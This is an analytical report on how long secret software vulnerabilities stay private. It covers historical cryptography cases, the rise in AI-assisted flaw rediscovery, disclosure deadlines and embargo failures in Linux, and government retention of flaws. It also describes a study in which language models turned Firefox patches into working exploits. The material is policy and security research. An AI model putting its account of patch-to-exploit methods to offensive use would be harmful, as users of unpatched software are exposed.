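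GCHQ's own paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, dates Ellis's report to January 1970 and Cocks's note to November 1973. Later accounts are less exact. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* puts Ellis's paper in 1960, and the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates all three men's work to 1973. GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997. The method had been public for two decades by then, so the disclosure revealed only that GCHQ had been first.

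The other case is an attack on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher for civilian use from 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), Biham and Shamir encrypted pairs of messages that differed in a chosen way and tracked the difference through the rounds. Some differences in the output occur more often than they would by chance, and their frequency reveals parts of the key. The technique broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and it was faster than trying every possible key for versions with up to 15 rounds.

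The full cipher held up much better, and four years later one of its designers, Coppersmith, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He wrote that the IBM team that developed DES around 1974 had built in safeguards against differential cryptanalysis, so an attacker would need to choose more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text and have them encrypted under the victim's key. The NSA, which had worked with IBM on the cipher, also knew of the technique. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Coppersmith's reason for the silence was that the United States would have lost its lead over other countries in cryptography if the technique had been published.

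| Method | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Gap | Holder's admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ (Ellis), 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| RSA | GCHQ (Cocks), 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | GCHQ (Williamson), 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by about 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | 1994 |

The 16 years are a minimum because the NSA has not published when it first knew of the technique. The gaps probably depend as much on the number of people searching as on the difficulty of the ideas. In 1974 very few people outside governments and a handful of companies worked on cryptography, but by 1990 it was an academic subject with its own conferences.

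The table also has to leave out every method that outsiders have not yet found. When Coppersmith published, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES in the years since, and according to *Applied Cryptography* he chose not to answer. If agencies still hold methods from the 1970s or 1980s that nobody has repeated, the typical gap is longer than in these four cases. On the other hand, historians tend to write about long gaps and not about methods that an agency kept for only a few months, so these cases could also overstate the typical gap.

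### Two companies in one season

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, where they have always existed. GCHQ's paper on finite fields notes that its encryption scheme is secure only while nobody discovers a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem, and that every encryption method has to rest on a similar assumption.

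It is not public whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness. They name no algorithm, describe no method and decline to give the exact dates of their discoveries. They do say that the findings do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), dates the discoveries only to recent months.

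Officials' wording doesn't settle the question either. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who spoke of a single new and valid discovery in algorithms now in use. The day before, the NSA had referred to discoveries in the plural. Whitehouse may have meant one of two findings, one finding that two companies had made, or the subject as a whole. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. Gongora, in *Digital security*, reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says the labs briefed him, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used family of systems, is affected. Prince was telling people what to prepare for, and he had said that he couldn't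 give the precise details.

If the weaknesses are the same, one company had the method for at most a few months before the other, though it is a kind of method that stayed private for years in the 1970s. If they are different, neither company has yet found what the other found. Each would still have reason to think the other might soon reach its result, since both have strong models, have much the same published mathematics to train them on, and now know that there is something to find. Every other laboratory now knows that too, because of the announcement.

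The word "new" also calls for some caution, because Whitehouse could vouch for what his agency and its American partner knew, but hardly for what Russian or Chinese services might have kept secret. Differential cryptanalysis, for example, was new to the public in 1990, but the NSA had known about it for at least 16 years.

The companies appear to expect others to make the same discovery. They had planned to move to the newer standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Delaying the move could also expose more messages. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted traffic to read later, so someone who repeats the discovery in 2030 could still use it on messages from 2026.

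Some cryptographic results are made public. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, describes attacks that the company's Mythos Preview model helped to find on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish them at little risk.

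### Many people with the same tool

Ozment's point about shared tools applies more strongly when the tool is a language model. In April 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online shop for nothing. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that he was told he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Someone who sorts such reports for a living told Anand that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, many nearly identical reports come in within days. In May, a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw was broken within hours by people who had independently found the same class of flaw.

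At a rate of ten other reports in six weeks, someone who found the shop's flaw would have had only about a 20% chance that nobody else would report it within a week. But Anand's story drew attention because the number was so high, and nobody has said how many of the shop's other flaws had only one reporter. A mistake in a web shop's checkout is also far easier to spot than most of what BUSBY collected. Still, the largest count that Herr and colleagues found in 2,679 flaws was 11 duplicates, and Anand's single report had nearly as many.

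Another kind of test checks whether cheap models can recognise flaws that an expensive one has found. After Anthropic presented Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE took the flawed code from Anthropic's public examples and showed it to other models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models tested on a FreeBSD flaw recognised it. One of them was GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge for text). On the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, the larger GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole published chain of steps in one run and proposed roughly the real fix. Another open model, Qwen3 32B, described the same code as sound.

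One objection is that AISLE gave the models the right code. FreeBSD has millions of lines, and most of the work of finding a bug is deciding which few dozen to suspect. A later test by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, strengthens the objection. He showed the models the patched FreeBSD code, and only GPT-OSS-120b and, some of the time, Qwen3 32B recognised that it was safe. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called it vulnerable in every run and made up reasons.

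A model that calls both versions vulnerable has not shown that it can tell them apart. If it scanned 10,000 functions of which one was flawed, it might well flag that one along with thousands of others, which would help its user little. Fort replies that this supports his view, since the software around the model has to choose the targets and throw out the false alarms. If so, the eight successes are weak evidence of how many people could have found the FreeBSD flaw unprompted. AISLE also sells AI bug hunting, and its better evidence is the flaws it says it has found and reported since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL and five in curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

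Vidoc Security ran a related test with two publicly available closed models and an open-source coding agent. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Both models found a logic error in Botan, another encryption library, every time. Scanning a file cost less than $30. With results this uneven, whether two searchers find the same flaws depends a good deal on whether they use the same model.

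The number of searchers is growing too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high severity. Some are in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, which American companies' models also search. Z.ai published the count on a site it launched alongside a new model, so it had reason to count generously.

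The rediscovery rate depends on the overlap between lists, so even an accurate total would not give it. If one company had found 2,000 flaws, another 2,400, and 300 appeared on both lists, 15% of the first company's flaws would have had a second finder. With the same totals and 1,200 flaws in common, the figure would be 60%. Anthropic and Z.ai could work this out by comparing their lists, including the dates, but neither has published such a comparison.

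### Whether 5 to 20% a year still holds

No published study gives a rate for 2026 comparable to those of Ozment, Ablon and Bogart, or Herr and colleagues. Their data all end by 2017, so the best anyone can do is ask how much more searching would make the old figures useless. If the chance of rediscovery in a year was *p*, and people now do *k* times as much independent searching, a year of search today equals *k* of the old years, and the chance becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

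| Old yearly rate | Twice the searching | Six times | Eleven times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 43% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% | 74% | 91% |

A little over four times as much searching raises the rediscovery rate from 5% to 20%. The columns for six and eleven times as much searching match the rise in reports of old, severe flaws that Lbath and colleagues found.

The table overstates the change because much of the extra searching isn't independent. Ten people who run the same model on the same program find far fewer flaws than ten people searching independently. Models may also be unable to find some flaws. If they can't find half of all flaws, and the rediscovery rate for that half stays at 10% a year while the rate for the other half rises to 47%, the average is about 28%. Some of the 2026 rise may also come from models clearing a backlog of old flaws. Reports of old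 flaws would then fall again once the backlog was cleared, though the secret flaws in it would already have been found.

Even with these allowances, a range of 5 to 20% looks too low for flaws in popular open-source software, which anybody can feed to a model. Losing a quarter to a half of such a stock in a year is a guess, but it fits the evidence from 2026 better than a rate from 2016 does. Closed software also offers less protection than it used to, since the seven models that found defects in the core of Windows worked from binaries, the compiled form in which Microsoft ships it.

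The old rediscovery rates are most likely to hold for software that few people can obtain, such as code in industrial controllers or military equipment, and for flaws that matter only when combined with several others. Nobody has measured the rediscovery rate for either group.

An agency with a secret stock of flaws could do its own test instead of waiting for a study. It could run the best publicly available models over the full programs that contain its flaws, without telling the models where to look, and count how many of the flaws they find. Where the weights are available, it could do this on its own machines. It would also need to count false alarms, as Fort's test with the patched code shows. The result would be a minimum estimate of what others could find, because other people have better prompts, more money or models that the agency cannot get, but it would cover the agency's own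 flaws instead of Chrome's.

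## Disclosure rules and embargoes

A holder can also end a flaw's secrecy by telling the people who can fix it. Most researchers who do this follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish after an agreed time. Because the deadlines are public, it is much easier to say how long a flaw stays private after it is reported than how long one stays in an arsenal.

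### From report to publication

The process begins with a report to the maker. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Its reports usually contain the likely impact, the affected versions and, where possible, code that reproduces the problem. The maker then has to read the report and confirm that the flaw is real. Zero Day Initiative is a programme that acquires flaws from researchers and passes them on to makers. Its *Disclosure Policy* allows five business days for a reply before the programme tries again to contact the maker, and five more before it may look for an intermediary. If it can't reach anyone, it may publish 15 business days after the first contact.

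A finder can also go through CERT/CC, which checks the report and may decline to help if the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. Otherwise, it contacts the maker and plans a publication date. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan advised makers to publish instructions for researchers so that fewer reports get lost (CISA, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, 2026).

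Next the maker writes and tests a fix. Other companies often have to update their products too, because many products contain other people's code. Red Hat and Ubuntu, for example, take the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from its developers and ship their own versions to customers. If the kernel's developers publish a fix first, outsiders can study it while those customers are still exposed. So the distributors may receive the details early under an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set date. The maker and the reporter typically publish their notices together on that date, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

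Quite a few people may know of a flaw before it is made public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including outside experts, its sponsors, makers whose products are not vulnerable and operators of critical infrastructure. TrendAI, the security company that owns the Zero Day Initiative, may give its customers filters against an attack on the day the maker hears of the flaw.

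Each extra recipient is another possible leak. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 organisations know about a flaw and each has a 0.1% chance per day of letting it slip. The chance that it gets out is 14% over five days, 34% over two weeks and 93% over 90 days. This growing risk is why people who run embargoes keep them short. The main Linux distributors share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list, linux-distros. Its moderator, who writes as Solar Designer (2026), asks in *CVE-2026-31431* to hear of a flaw about a week before publication and never more than 14 days before. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, after finding that sharing led to more leaks and slower patches.

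### The deadlines in force

Google Project Zero popularised the 90-day disclosure deadline and has just announced shorter ones. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days after Project Zero did, and set them out in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

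| Reporter | Time the maker gets | If attackers are already using the flaw | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 7 days | Publishes the details, fixed or not |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | Publishes a notice, fixed or not |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 30 days for a critical flaw that a faulty patch left open | Publishes a limited advisory with workarounds, unless the maker can justify the delay |
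| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | 7 days | Publishes, after up to 14 more days if the maker is making progress |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | May publish without consent | May publish if the maker is unreachable or isn't acting |

At first, Project Zero's new rule brings publication forward only for makers that take more than 60 days to fix a flaw. The team used to publish details 30 days after a fix, so a flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77. It now publishes on day 90, regardless of when the fix comes. When that period drops to 60 days in February, publication will come earlier than under the old rule for every maker that takes more than 30 days. The team also scrapped its 14-day grace period. It still allows rare exceptions where publication would endanger users on a huge scale, and has granted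 five in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, which it kept private for 216 days.

Anthropic's rule is less clear. It aims to share details after 30 or 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is earlier, but it also says it will generally hold back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch. If the maker patched a serious flaw on day 30, some technical details could stay secret until day 60.

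Companies don't always disclose flaws when their published deadlines pass. VulnCheck, a security firm, complained in 2026 that ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being disclosed. In November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic gave software makers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue. Enforcing the 90-day limit would have meant publishing unfixed flaws in bulk, since by early November makers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws on Anthropic's dashboard.

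Project Zero has been stricter, and makers have mostly met its deadlines. Up to July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch available. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public log of the flaws the team has reported and when makers fixed them, listed 107 reports for 2026 by 3 November. Makers had dealt with 57 of them, in a median of 42 days. The volunteers behind FreeType, a font library, took between zero and four days over each of their four flaws, while Samsung's phone division took more than two months for seven of its eight.

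That median is too short because it leaves out the 50 reports still open, just as the lifetime calculated from BUSBY's dead exploits was too short because it left out the live ones. Six of the open reports had passed their 90-day deadline, and five of those six concerned Google's own Pixel phones or Android.

A finished fix may not protect anyone yet, because other companies may still have to distribute it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, pointed out that when a chip maker fixes its driver, phone makers still have to include the fix in their own updates. Since July 2025, the team has therefore announced each report of a flaw within about a week, naming the maker and the product but giving no details. Downstream companies then know to ask about a fix. Attackers also learn that a flaw exists in, for example, Apple's image software, though Willis thought this was too vague to help them.

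### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

In spring 2026, two Linux flaws showed how little protection an embargo may give. One of them, Copy Fail, let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine running almost any version of Linux released since 2017. Researchers at the security firm Theori found it with a one-hour AI scan, according to The Decoder.

Theori reported the vulnerability on 23 March, and the kernel's developers committed a fix nine days later, on 1 April, according to a UCLA notice (2026). Theori published on 29 April, 37 days after the report and well within the deadline of every body in the table, but the distributors were not ready. Within a day, a working exploit was on the internet and attackers were using it.

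The kernel's security team had not warned the distributors. Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel developer, explained in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that the team's role ends once it gets a flaw fixed and merges the fix into the main version, and that it makes no announcements to anyone. But he suggested that distributors should have noticed the severity score the team had given Copy Fail. Solar Designer found that the team had scored 168 flaws on the same Saturday. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8.

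The fix for Copy Fail had been public for four weeks when Theori announced the vulnerability, yet all the attacks in these accounts came after the announcement. Attackers, like the distributors, seem to have overlooked the fix among the many others, but neither group overlooked the next one.

Copy Fail inspired Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026). Kim found two, now called Dirty Frag, that together gave the same kind of control as Copy Fail. Kim reported them to the kernel's developers on 29 and 30 April, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). A fix for one flaw entered the public code on 5 May. On 7 May Kim sent the details to linux-distros, with publication set for 12 May. Somebody else published an exploit the same day, and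 Kim then published everything with the distributors' agreement, although the second flaw still had no patch.

The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to people who had found the same class of flaw independently. That may be partly right, but in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a researcher called SiCk (2026) wrote that at least one of the exploits came from reading the public fix, which another specialist had already publicly described as resembling Copy Fail. SiCk had no contact with anyone inside the embargo and didn't know there was a date to respect. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reported that nobody knew who had broken the embargo. If it was SiCk, or someone working the same way, the distributors had agreed to keep secret a flaw that anyone could already find in the public fix. Dirty Frag would then be much better evidence of how fast people exploit patches than of how often they rediscover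 flaws.

Moving quickly also caused a problem here. In *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Schaumann (2026) quotes Kim, who later found that the fix of 5 May had accidentally opened another route to the same kind of attack. That route stayed open for about nine days.

Researchers and software projects have since been changing how they deal with each other. Under the kernel's rules, researchers should notify the security team first and contact linux-distros, the distributors' list, only after the fix is ready. Qualys, a security company that has long reported kernel flaws, had already announced in March that it would stop using the list. The list had improved its patches, but coordinating with two groups under different rules had become too difficult. Solar Designer didn't blame Qualys and asked the kernel team to warn the list directly about the few flaws that matter most.

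The volume of reports makes such a warning harder to give. Kroah-Hartman couldn't remember whether Theori had supplied an exploit with its report, because that had been "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago". HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, paused its own programme in March, saying AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source maintainers could fix them. Anthropic now agrees a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, and labels those that came from AI. Project Zero accepts that makers may treat low-quality reports differently from its own.

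### How short the window should be

Himanshu Anand, the researcher who was the eleventh to report the web shop's flaw, thinks the 90-day window rests on four assumptions that have stopped being true:

1. The person who found the flaw is probably the only one who has.
2. If others do find it, they will take their time.
3. The maker has a comfortable head start on the patch.
4. Once the patch is out, attackers need days or weeks to build an exploit from it.

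Anand's shop example bears on the first two assumptions, though the flaw was an easy one. He offers Dirty Frag as evidence against the third, but that case is weaker. The kernel's developers did get a head start on both Linux flaws and used it. The failure was in delivering the fix to distributors and their customers, which is closer to the fourth assumption. *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, Anand's abstract for a conference talk, mainly argues that the old arrangement worked because finding flaws was hard and writing exploits was harder.

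Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives much the same reasons for Project Zero's new rule. Several parties are now more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo, and attackers can work from a patch almost at once, so the old 30 days of silence after a fix gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one.

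The benefit of a shorter disclosure window depends on how often others find the same flaw. At a rediscovery rate of 10% a year, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw is 2.6% within 90 days and 0.9% within 30 days. If people search six times as much, the yearly rate becomes 47%, and the chances rise to 14% and 5%. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 therefore used to lower the chance of rediscovery before disclosure by less than two percentage points, and now might lower it by about nine. Some of the people who rediscover a flaw are honest researchers who would only report it again.

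With a short deadline, the maker may not finish a fix in time. Of the 57 flaws that makers dealt with in Project Zero's log for 2026, 38 took longer than 30 days. If a 30-day rule had applied and the makers had worked no faster, the team would have revealed two thirds of those flaws to attackers before a fix existed, to avoid a 9% chance that someone else would find each one independently. On those numbers, a 30-day window does more harm than good unless it makes makers fix flaws faster.

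There is some evidence that deadlines speed up fixes. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors set the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. One vendor later answered reports 40% faster over a seven-year period. Zero Day Initiative cut its own window from 180 days to 120 and says that vendors' time to fix fell as a result. These accounts come from the groups that report the flaws, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway. They also concern cuts from very long windows. CERT/CC, which has the shortest general deadline now in force, says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that "making it shorter won't realistically help the problem".

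According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), vendors told Project Zero they worried that a sudden change to its deadline would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving how they work. They also worried that it would lead them to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, a Qualys executive argued that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. That is true of flaws that attackers are about to find, but nobody can tell in advance which those are.

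Project Zero used to have a good reply to the criticism that publishing unfixed flaws endangers users. Its reports usually described one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have found a flaw of their own. Silvanovich's argument for shorter windows undermines that reply, because if language models help attackers exploit flaws faster, they also make a published, unfixed flaw more dangerous. The team seems to be betting that makers will adapt by 2028, and the phased schedule lets it see whether they do before the 30-day rule starts.

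Anthropic sets its deadlines by severity. Project Zero refuses to, because it holds that severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Bugcrowd's figures suggest that severity may even lower that likelihood, since flaws in the most severe class were found independently by more than one researcher less often than those in the next class down. But a software maker with ten reports and time for three should start with the flaws that would do the most damage, and a uniform deadline gives it no reason to. The difference is small for Project Zero, which reports only serious flaws, but it matters more for Anthropic, which has reported 5,087 flaws.

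### When governments hold or demand flaws

A government that finds a flaw and wants to use it faces no disclosure deadline. In the United States, agencies are supposed to bring such flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the process should end in disclosure whenever the interest in patching a flaw outweighs the interest in exploiting it. The government acknowledged the process only after allegations that the NSA had known about Heartbleed.

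The charter the White House released in November 2017 gives seats on the review board to the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and seven departments: Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA, which has an interest in the outcome, runs the secretariat. When deciding whether to disclose a flaw, the board considers how many people use the affected product, how badly an attack would hurt them, what intelligence and police work the government would lose, and how American companies and foreign relations could suffer if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter makes a large exception for flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers, so an agency that bought the Ferry exploit from Alder might never have to submit it.

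The only annual count made public so far covers fiscal year 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses.

Clary argued that even a process working in good faith might disclose very little, since Ablon and Bogart had put the risk of independent discovery at 5.7% within a year and under 1% within 90 days. Clary noted that the study didn't address theft. For a new flaw the yearly risk was closer to 21%, so a board that relied on 5.7% in 2017 and hasn't changed its estimate since may now be withholding flaws that it should disclose under its own criteria.

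Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also bar people from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a researcher reports a flaw to a Chinese router company, the Chinese state will therefore probably know about it within two days, usually long before a patch exists. If the ministry shares the report with an intelligence service, that service gets a zero-day without having to find it. Another country's agency that was already secretly using the flaw would then lose its exclusive access without any way of knowing.

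Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required a maker that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other member states. The rule doesn't affect how long a flaw stays private if nobody is using it, but it shortens the useful life of one that somebody has used carelessly, because defenders across the EU may hear of it within days.

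### Finders who report and finders who don't

A flaw found and reported today will probably become public in one to four months. By 2028 the usual wait may be closer to one month. The fix often appears in public code sooner and exposes the flaw, as happened after nine days for Copy Fail and about six for the first half of Dirty Frag. The longest wait among Project Zero's exceptions was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, which needed changes across a whole industry.

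Disclosure deadlines start when someone reports a flaw, so they don't constrain a finder who keeps it secret. Alder kept the Ferry flaw secret for 74 months, and disclosure rules applied only to the last three, after a university researcher had also found it. A 30-day deadline would have shortened Alder's 74 months by about two. It would take roughly the same off the 6.9-year mean for BUSBY's exploits, or about 2%. If outsiders were already searching six times as hard, so that the mean was 14 months, two months would be about 14%, but the extra searching would still account for most of the total reduction.

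Shorter disclosure windows are weak evidence about how long secretly held flaws stay private. Anthropic says it no longer believes that a flaw will stay private for months. That may well be right for the flaws it reports, because its models found them and other people's models can too. But the holder of a secret stock has usually already lost the flaws that were easy to find, and the rest may include many that no model has found yet.

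## From published patch to working exploit

Alder stopped being secret in May 2024, when Ferry's maker released the patch. In the public notice, the maker may have told customers only that older versions had a serious flaw and that they should update. But anyone with both versions of the program could compare them and see that the new one checked the length of a file name and the old one didn't. That comparison shows where the flaw is, what kind of flaw it is and roughly what triggers it. The maker can't hide this, because fixing a flaw means changing the code, and customers aren't protected until they have the new code.

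A patch also narrows the search for a vulnerability. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's explanation of why AI helps attackers more with n-days than with zero-days. A model has to search a whole program to find a zero-day, while for an n-day it mainly has to read the old and new code and the maker's notes on what changed. The attacker starts with the suspect code already identified, as the cheap models did in AISLE's test, but still has to write the exploit.

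### Fixes that outsiders see before users get them

Makers of closed software usually reveal a fix only when they ship it. Microsoft, for example, releases most of its patches in compiled form on the second Tuesday of each month. Open-source developers first put the fix into a public code repository, where colleagues test it and build on it, and users receive it in a later release. This lengthens the patch gap, which is the time from when outsiders can first see a fix until users have installed it. Until that release comes out, even users who install every update immediately are exposed.

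*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, covers 18 Firefox fixes. The median wait between publication and release was 19 days, which the researchers considered fast for the industry. Copy Fail's fix was public for four weeks before the announcement.

According to Cornelißen's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla tries to make Firefox security fixes inconspicuous by describing them in the public code as ordinary improvements and leaving out any detail about the flaw. It also keeps the detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who update slowly (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). But the changed code is public throughout, so the disguise relies on outsiders not having the patience to read every change and work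 out which ones matter for security.

AI agents can find a flaw from even less than a patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found one from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public patch. One case is thin evidence, but if this is common, an embargo can fail once people hear that a particular component has a problem, even if no one reveals a technical detail.

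### What a negative time-to-exploit means

Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack, and is negative if the attack came first. The best-known series of estimates comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, which has published the mean for flaws it knows attackers exploited.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
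| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Attackers exploit many flaws before a patch exists, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the last figure to mean that this is now routine. But a negative mean doesn't show that it happens with most flaws, because a few long-running secret attacks can outweigh many that start soon after disclosure. The zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found had been under attack for a median of eight months before disclosure. In a set of 100 exploited flaws, three attacked for that long before disclosure would lower the mean by about seven days.

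About 29% of the flaws that VulnCheck knew attackers had exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, and the first known attack on the other 71% came later. Suppose Mandiant's flaws split the same way, although publication day and patch day can differ. If attackers reached the 71% five days after the patch on average, attacks on the other 29% must have started about 36 days before it on average to produce Mandiant's mean of −7 days. If attackers took 20 days to reach the 71%, attacks on the rest that started 73 days before the patch would produce the same mean. We can therefore learn almost nothing from that mean about how fast attackers turn a patch into an exploit.

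The finding that exploitation comes a week before the patch also covers only flaws that attackers exploited. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for about 1.4% of published flaws, so the finding does not mean that every patch arrives too late.

Investigators also don't know about every attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available, and every zero-day in its 2025 data now has a patch. That excludes BUSBY's unused exploits and any flaw that a spy agency is using today without anyone noticing. Some of these unnoticed attacks will come to light later and lower the mean for 2025. Attackers will also wait until 2026 or later to exploit some flaws patched in late 2025, and a count that closes too early leaves out those long delays, which would raise the mean. The fall from 63 days to about zero is probably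 too large for these gaps to explain, but a handful of flaws could account for the drop from −1 to −7.

Press figures for "days to exploit" are often much less reliable. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports Mandiant's estimate as "under seven days", which would put the average attack within a week after the patch. Mandiant's estimate actually put it a week before the patch. In *The vulnerability crisis*, Blake, an executive at the data-protection company Cohesity, writes that attackers now go from a patch to scanning for targets within a day, down from four days five months earlier. He cites no source for either number.

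Other figures are accurate, but each describes a single case. Digital Today reports that attackers hit Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after a flaw in it became public, and hit another product, Marimo, 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure. The Decoder reports that Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn published security patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Anand has more than a decade's experience in security, and he timed the writing of an exploit, not an attack. Averaging these figures, or plotting them on the same line as Mandiant's, would be misleading.

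### Patches as a starting point for Anthropic's models

Xiao and colleagues measured how long it takes to get from a patch to an exploit, which Mandiant's series does not show. They used 18 Firefox fixes that shipped in February and March 2026, all to SpiderMonkey, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. For each fix, they gave a model the public code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the software from before and after the fix. The model had no internet access and did not see the bug report.

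The first task was to crash the unpatched version without crashing the patched one, which proves that the model has found the right flaw. Each of six models had three attempts at each of 18 flaws. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two, the later Opus 4.8 on 11, and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview's first crash took about 12 minutes, and it had produced 13 within 40 minutes.

The researchers then asked the models for a working exploit, which had to read a secret from a file the software should have protected. Mythos Preview succeeded for eight of the 18. The first took just under an hour, and Mozilla had published the fix for that flaw 18 days before shipping it to users. All eight were ready within roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other models none.

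In a separate run of 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched version every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Two people who separately give such a model the same patch can therefore expect the same result, which is less likely when they hunt for zero-days because they may not look in the same place.

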